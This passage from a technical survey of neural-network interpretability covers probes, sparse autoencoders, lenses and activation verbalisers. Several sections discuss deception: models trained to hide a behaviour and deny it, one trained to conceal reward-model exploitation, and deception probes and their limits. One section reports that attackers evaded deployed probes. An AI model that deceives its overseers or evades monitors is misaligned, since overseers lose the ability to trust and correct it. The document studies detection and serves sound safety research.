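The two story models share an architecture and training text, so the improvement clearly comes from sparse training. Most of the surviving weights still failed the test. A program that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight does in those cases.

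The case for special training has weakened in one respect, since the subject–verb circuit that Arora and colleagues traced shows that some small circuits exist without it. However, that circuit leaves out the attention heads, whereas the quotation-mark circuit includes every necessary weight.

### Networks built from modules

The simplest way to make a network modular is to build it with separate branches. The designers of AlexNet, for example, split it across two graphics processors, and in the first layer one half learned mostly edges without colour while the other learned mostly coloured patterns. That division matches a human concept, but the designers hadn't specified it, and developers can't count on getting a division they want. Räuker and colleagues also describe less strictly separated designs, in which modules stay connected but compete for access to information.

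Dividing a network into separate parts does not guarantee that the parts will have separate functions. Zhang describes earlier work on small networks with built-in modules, where the modules specialized only when they had almost no connections between them. In other work, researchers trained convolutional networks to divide cleanly into clusters of neurons. The circuits for each class became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialized for particular classes, so an engineer could not expect to remove one class by removing one cluster.

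Mixture-of-experts models are the most widely used modular design. A small network called a router chooses a few MLPs, called experts, to process each token. Developers normally train the router to improve predictions and spread the work across experts, so an expert's tokens need not share a topic. Each expert contains many neurons, and a single label for it may hide several functions. Developers can make experts easier to interpret by using more of them and making each one smaller, which leaves each less room to mix functions.

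At the extreme, each expert is a single neuron. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a model much like this on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. A language model described a sample of neurons and used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would fire on new text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For a dense model with as many neurons, the figure was 66.7%, so the limit on activity explains most of the gain.

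The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. This overhead is much smaller than that of weight-sparse training, but the stories use simple language, and a model of ordinary text might need far more neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. This shows how a shortage of neurons can produce superposition, though Cammarata's smaller image networks seem to have dropped detail instead.

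Developers can also use gradient routing to decide in advance which weights will store certain knowledge. For example, to confine knowledge of virology to one block of neurons, they label the training texts about virology and let only that block's weights change when the network learns from those texts. An engineer can later delete the block. The block matches a human concept because people chose the concept, as they did for the columns that Rusu and colleagues added for new tasks.

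The match depends on how well the texts are labelled. If some virology texts are unlabelled, the network can learn the same facts in its other weights, and deleting the block won't remove them. The block may also have learned general skills from its texts, such as reading tables of figures, and the network would lose those skills too. To check for both problems, developers have to delete the block, test the network on virology and other tasks, and then measure how quickly further training restores its knowledge of virology.

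## Looking for chosen concepts in latent representations

Researchers often want to know how a network represents one concept, for example whether a language model's activations differ when it lies. Searching the activations of a whole layer for that concept is quicker than tracing circuits until it turns up. The search methods are post hoc, meaning they are applied after the network is trained, whereas a concept bottleneck is trained to represent the chosen concepts.

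### Probing

Probing has three steps:

1. Collect examples labelled for the concept, such as statements marked true or false.
2. Run the network on each example and record one layer's latent representation.
3. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the representation, and test it on new examples.

The most common probe is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the latent representation, w and b are learned, and the sigmoid σ turns the sum into a probability. The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

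A probe with weights w = (10, −20) and bias b = −5 perfectly predicts the exclusive-or network's answer from its hidden layer. The weighted sum, including the bias, is 5 when exactly one input is on and −5 otherwise, so the probe gives a probability of 0.993 that the answer is 1 in the first case and 0.007 in the second.

A good score could mean that the information is present in the layer, that it is easy to read out, or that the network uses it. To separate these claims, we can add a hidden neuron h3 that copies x1 and has an outgoing weight of zero.

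| What the probe predicts | Activations it receives | Information present | Best linear probe | Network uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | x1, x2 | Yes | 3 of 4 right | Yes |
| Exclusive-or | h1, h2 | Yes | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Whether x1 is on | h1, h2 | No | 3 of 4 | No |
| Whether x1 is on | h1, h2, h3 | Yes | 4 of 4 | No |

A linear probe is too simple to read the answer from the raw inputs, and it gets the same score when it tries to read x1 from h1 and h2, where that information is gone. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent, as Räuker and colleagues warn. They also warn that a probe's success doesn't prove that the network uses the information it finds, and the copy in h3 is an example of this.

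A larger probe misses fewer concepts, but it may compute a concept itself instead of detecting it in the network's representations. A probe with a hidden layer could compute exclusive-or from the raw inputs, so its success would not be evidence that the network computes it.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

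| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on meaningless tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may simply come from words being easier to identify there.

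*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for the control task simply memorises, whereas real tagging depends on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing probes than for measuring how much a representation contains. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how briefly the labels can be described given the representations, which avoids tuning the probe's size.

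A control is most useful when it tests for the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. To control for this, the paper trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

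Those gaps are differences in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

### Removing what a probe found

Control tasks don't show whether the network uses the information. A removal test deletes the probe's direction from the activations and lets the network continue:

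h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))·w

Deleting the exclusive-or probe's direction moves (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4) and leaves (0, 0) and (2, 1) unchanged. The network then outputs 0 for every input, so it depended on that direction. Deleting the direction of h3 changes no output.

In a large network, the same information often lies along many directions, so deleting one may have no effect. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained a probe to detect deception, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process with new probes. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. Deleting that many directions could also destroy unrelated information. Researchers can estimate this damage by deleting the same number of random directions.

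### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which estimates whether a concept influences a classifier's decisions. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side. The next step is to calculate, for each zebra photograph x, how the zebra score s would respond to a small step along v:

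S(x) = ∇s(h)·v

TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

If stripes raise the zebra score in 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1.

Any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each concept's vector, typically 500 times, against different random images, and kept the concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This test ruled out "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

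They also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched the results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at maps of influential pixels correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

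When TCAV was applied to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, aneurysms that doctors associate with a more severe grade scored high for the mild grade. This may explain why the network often graded mild cases as moderate.

The vector captures whatever distinguishes the example images, which may not be the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, so the vector probably reflected suits. TCAV also has the same limitations as other gradient methods.

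### Difference of means and steering

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract averages:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

For "both inputs are on" in the exclusive-or network, this gives (2, 1) − (2/3, 0) = (4/3, 1). Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the network runs:

h′ = h + α·v

With α = 1 and the input (0, 1), the hidden layer changes from (1, 0) to (7/3, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 1/3. This is closer to the network's output when both inputs are on. In a language model, researchers add the vector at one or more layers while the model generates text, and check whether the text changes as expected.

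As with copying activations between inputs, a successful intervention shows that the change is enough to alter the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on the direction. A large α can produce activations that no real text would. Random vectors of the same length are a useful comparison.

Subtracting averages can miss what a trained probe finds. For exclusive-or, the averages are (1, 0) when the answer is 1 and (1, 0.5) when it is 0. Their difference lies entirely along h2, which can't separate (0, 0) from (1, 0). But subtracting averages is less likely to fit accidents in the data. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, many directions separate the training set perfectly, and some of them fail on other data.

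### Probing without labels

A probe trained on people's labels can't easily be checked on questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels for training. For each question, they made one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

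loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The method's loss doesn't determine which side of its probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever choice was more accurate. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy was still 83.8%. This suggests that activations can contain the right answer when the output is wrong.

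Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero on this loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they tested whether it would on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many training runs produced a probe that detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised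 Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

These results show that logical consistency is not enough to identify what a model knows. The method can still work when truth is the most prominent feature, but checking that requires labelled examples, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

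### Probes for deception

A model that hides something may leave no evidence of it in its text. The research organisation FAR.AI built a model that always uses the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and convincingly denies doing so when another model questions it. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that sustained, strategic deception probably requires the model to represent the hidden truth internally, and that a probe could find this representation. A linear probe also has no goals, so it can't collude with the model it monitors.

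Most deception probes follow a design that Apollo Research published in 2025. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Each training example is an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement. The researchers supply the statement instead of letting the model write it, and they use the same statement with both instructions. They drop the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement turned out to be true.

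Apollo's probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as one in which a model conceals insider trading. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same instructions with Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure. Instructions written for that kind of lie raised the score to 0.697, although the researchers used the test results to choose the best instructions. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%.

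Probes trained directly on each test collection scored at least 0.993 on nine out of ten. The representations for those nine therefore contain an easily read feature that separates lies from honest answers, but that feature may differ between collections.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) measured how well probes transfer between three kinds of deception in four Gemma 3 models. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, gave typical results.

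| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe for instructed lies apparently detects the instruction to lie rather than the lies themselves. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction, and the probe scored these just as highly as real lies. Unusual writing styles, such as pirate talk, also reduced the 27-billion-parameter model's probe to chance, but training it on four styles restored an average AUROC of 0.983 on four others. This doesn't show that more varied training data would also help with new kinds of lies.

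*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its best probe scored 0.992 on a test where only the instructions differed, but no probe scored above 0.706 on role-play, where the answers differed. Apollo's probe had scored 0.964 on the role-play test with a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may matter too.

*Rift* (2026) reports much better transfer. A probe built on a Qwen model detected deception in two other model families, and one trained only on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Padding the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones ruled out length as the explanation. But the prompts still differed in content, so these probes may also detect an instruction to lie.

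Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) controlled for wording in *The Geometry of Lies*. In part of the Liars' Bench benchmark, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have been shown to know. A rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, has an AUROC of 0.916 on this part. Al Zami and colleagues also built difference-of-means vectors from a model's activations as it played deceptive and honest characters. They tested the vectors in Llama-3.3-70B on 78 lies and 112 honest replies, all consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." At the model's middle layer, the vectors did no better than random directions at telling them apart. Yet two of these vectors made a model less likely to disclose a hidden fact in a small steering test, so steering and detection evidently test different things.

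They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They found it by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. The direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

When the cut-off was strict enough to flag only 1% of honest answers, no detector tested caught more than 47% of the lies. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a detector that caught 47% of them would still raise about 21 false alarms for every lie it caught.

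Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief for some purpose. A model told to play a liar may be following instructions. A prompt may also change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one need not be a lie. Without reliable labels, even a probe with an AUROC of 1 may be detecting something other than deception.

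### Probes on commercial models

The deception studies mostly used open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, well behind the strongest current models. Developers have probed their own larger systems for other concepts. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic probed Claude Mythos Preview for awareness of being tested and found it 8–17% of the time during tests of whether the model would cheat. Anthropic also suppressed the concept in the model, which is a way to check whether such awareness affects behaviour.

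Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, partly because a standard probe averages its score over all tokens. If 20 tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.01 in one of 10,000. Probes that instead used the highest-scoring tokens or short windows of text were more accurate on long prompts.

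The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when the language model classified the 8% of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain, though the margin of error was wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work. They did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to evade them.

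## Reading latent representations without choosing the concepts first

Unlike probes, some methods describe a layer's activations without researchers choosing a concept first. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features that researchers name afterwards, and a lens turns it into words from the model's vocabulary. A verbaliser describes the activation in sentences, which are easier to read than the other two methods' outputs but harder to check.

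### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds h by adding up one direction per feature:

f = ReLU(W_e·(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = b_d + Σ_i f_i·d_i

Here W_e, b_e and b_d are learned weights and biases, f_i is the strength of feature i, and d_i is its direction. There are usually several times as many features as numbers in h, to allow for superposition. Training minimises

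L = |h − ĥ|² + λ·Σ_i f_i

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every d_i has length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving f_i and doubling d_i, without making the description any sparser.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores four features in opposite pairs: French (1, 0), German (−1, 0), law (0, 1) and recipes (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions and has no biases. For h = (3, −2), the dot products are 3, −3, −2 and 2. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves French at 3 and recipes at 2, and the decoder returns 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0, −1) = (3, −2). French at 4, German at 1 and recipes at 2 would give the same vector, but those strengths add up to 7 instead of 5, so the penalty on total strength would be larger.

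The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. With λ = 0.2, the exact answer gives a loss of 0.2·5 = 1. Strengths of 2.9 and 1.9 give a lower loss, 0.02 + 0.2·4.8 = 0.98, so training moves toward them. Barez and colleagues describe several variants that avoid this shrinkage. A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, so k = 2 would give exactly 3 and 2 here. Batch top-k applies the limit across many inputs together, so complicated ones can use more features. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any strength above it unchanged. It rebuilds activations best but needs the most tuning, and better rebuilding doesn't reliably improve results in practice.

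### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, first tried to prevent neurons from mixing features by training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still mixed features, because mixing can reduce the next-word prediction loss that training minimizes. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next word, and four equally likely features each call for a different word. The average loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82, if the neuron fires on one feature, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it fires on two.

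"Towards Monosemanticity" looks for features in a network that has already been trained, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. It trains sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of the transformer's activation vectors, with between 512 and 131,072 features, and studies one set of 4,096 closely. The paper uses a fairly weak method on purpose, because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is less likely to do this because it is built much like an MLP layer.

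By mid-2024 researchers had extended the method to models with billions of parameters, and OpenAI had tried it on GPT-4, but the method then proved disappointing. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection to God. A feature that is easy to describe is also weak evidence of what a network has learned, since autoencoders trained on networks with random weights produce such features too.

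### Known faults

The survey by Barez and colleagues covers most of the faults in this table.

| Fault | What goes wrong | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features | Some features almost never activate (10–50% in a badly tuned autoencoder) | Count features active on, say, fewer than 0.01% of inputs |
| Duplication | Several features stand for the same concept | Look for nearly parallel directions |
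| Splitting | One feature becomes several narrower ones as the autoencoder grows | Train several sizes and match their features |
| Absorption | A general feature stays off when a more specific one fires | Compare the feature with a probe for the general concept |
| Instability | A different random seed gives different features | Retrain and count the features that recur |
| Residue | The features leave out part of the activation | Measure the error, or run the model on ĥ instead of h |

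Dead features are the easiest problem to address. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. Feature splitting can even help, for instance when a feature for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

Absorption is worse, because the sparsity penalty causes it. The word "short" should activate both a feature for words that start with S and a feature for "short". If both activate at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. If their directions are at right angles, a single feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore merges part of the general feature into the specific one. The "starts with S" feature then stays off on a word that starts with S, and someone using it as a detector gets no warning that it missed the word.

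The instability, which can affect more than half of an autoencoder's features, likely occurs because several sets of features can reconstruct the activations equally well, and the loss doesn't determine which set the model uses. Classical results guarantee a unique set only when the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, and in a language model they probably aren't.

Researchers usually report the residue through the fraction of variance explained:

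FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of h)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. Replacing activations with high-scoring reconstructions can still change a model's behaviour a lot, because small errors add up over layers. In an 18-layer model, Anthropic replaced every MLP layer's output with reconstructions from cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

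### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, their features should make good inputs for a probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the features that differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 of them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

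Trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score overstates their performance. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses a method on validation data, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options raised the test score. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder, expecting readable features to help more.

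| Difficulty | Range tested | Average result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 | No improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half replaced by noise | No better than an ordinary linear probe |
| Changed test data | 8 datasets, some in another language | Worse than an ordinary linear probe |

Prompting is another competitive method that takes little compute. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for extracting secrets from models that other researchers had trained to hide them. The best method that didn't use the model's internals was to have the model continue a user's message beginning "The secret is". On one of the three kinds of secret, this beat every interpretability method in the comparison, including autoencoders.

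Defenders of autoencoders reply that these are the wrong tests, because an autoencoder is meant to find concepts that nobody thought to test for. This is a fair objection to the 113 datasets, which all came with labels. But Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoder features to look for mislabelled data and misleading correlations. They found some, but simple baselines found them too.

An auditing exercise at Anthropic is a better test of discovery. The company had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model had learned about the biases from invented documents. In earlier work, AI agents equipped with an autoencoder uncovered the aim only if its training text included those documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM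 Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with an autoencoder trained on general text. This autoencoder had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea behind them, and it did not reliably help the agents. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can hardly choose training text that covers it, so this result weakens the defence more than the probing results do.

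### Autoencoders in 2026

Developers still use these features. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual routine: staff find a worrying transcript, look for important features active in it, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts. This is difficult because there are so many activations to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 activations.

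A new variant, the turn-averaged autoencoder, averages the activations over a whole reply before extracting features, which would leave 50 features. In one test, a model had wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. Ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the turn-averaged features to be the better full description of a reply 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying the right reply among ten (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often record a reply's exact words.

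Naming features by the text that activates them remains unreliable. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder features that both fired on "green" and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect because it dealt with the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Claude Opus 4.7 was also given ten groups of similar-looking features and tried to pick the one in each group that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random ordering averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions, barely better than random, and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each one fed.

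### Reading a middle layer as a prediction

The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in 2020 that researchers can apply the unembedding matrix, W_U, to any layer's vector and not only the last, as *The logit lens* recounts:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The method produces a list of words for each layer without training or choosing concepts. But it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. Suppose the unembedding uses the first number as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog", and the later layers swap the two numbers. The method then decodes a middle-layer activation of (2, 0) as "cat", although the model will output "dog".

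Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, correct this by learning a translation for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(A·h + c))

The tuned lens fits A and c so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. In the example, A would learn the swap. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more reliable than the logit lens.

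Both lenses show what the model would say next, which may differ from what it is working on. The Jacobian lens, introduced by Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, aims at the second. It measures how a small change in a middle activation would shift the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

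J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over positions t′ ≥ t and over prompts

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(J·h))

Averaging removes what is specific to one prompt and leaves the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Suppressing signs that a model recognised a test, such as "fake" and "fictional", sometimes brought out bad behaviour that the model had otherwise not shown, which is causal evidence and much stronger than a suggestive word list.

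The Jacobian lens has trouble with concepts that take more than one token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. An outside replication attempt, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are much smaller than Claude, so the result may not apply to large ones, but it counts against any claim that the correction always helps. A successor in *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* produces fewer incoherent words in early layers, and ablations suggest that its directions matter more to the model's intermediate steps. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* expects the Jacobian lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives, which seems about right given the evidence so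 far.

### Putting activations into words

Single words can't express "the user is probably a Russian speaker". An activation oracle can, because it is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues insert the activation v into the oracle's own stream at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + |h|·v/|v|

The rescaling gives v the same length as the vector already there. An ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive review?", follows the placeholder. The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the activation.

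The secret-keeping models then served as a test. Some gave hints about a word they had learned never to say, and the word did not appear in the prompt. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The margin was much smaller for instructions hidden in encoded form, at 59% against 52%.

An oracle can also answer correctly by inferring the surrounding text from the activation and using that text, which reveals nothing about the model's reasoning. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks the descriptions gave no information beyond the input text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made this shortcut harder by splitting a model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second half from activations in the first.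 Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still often made things up.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in text without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. Starting both models as plain copies of the model being explained produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries written by Claude. After this step, the two models explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

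The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In the audit of the model with the hidden aim, agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the aim without access to the training data.

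However, the method takes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so applying it to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Telling a true readout from an invented one

The simplest check compares a description with the text the model read. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released. It also tests whether another language model, given only the description, can pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates.

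| Model described | Right continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions are informative, but most of their individual claims are unsupported. A correct report of what the model expects next might count as unsupported, but outright fabrications are also common. For a passage about someone named Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different wrong names.

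Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, the descriptions contained more made-up content and were written worse as reconstruction improved. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help remove noise from an activation. It kept much of the gain in information and limited the increase in made-up content.

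Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is correct, because a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Experiments in Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) support this argument. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and the reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test misses many real dependencies. The reconstruction apparently depends mostly on the general topic, since paraphrasing did little harm but masking the content words ruined it.

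*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to choose between descriptions of an activation. It picked the right description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fake that differed from the right description in one claim, it picked the right one 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

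Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more often true, as were claims about general themes. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept an answer only when it came up at least eight times. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met this threshold. This method can't detect an error that the oracle makes every time.

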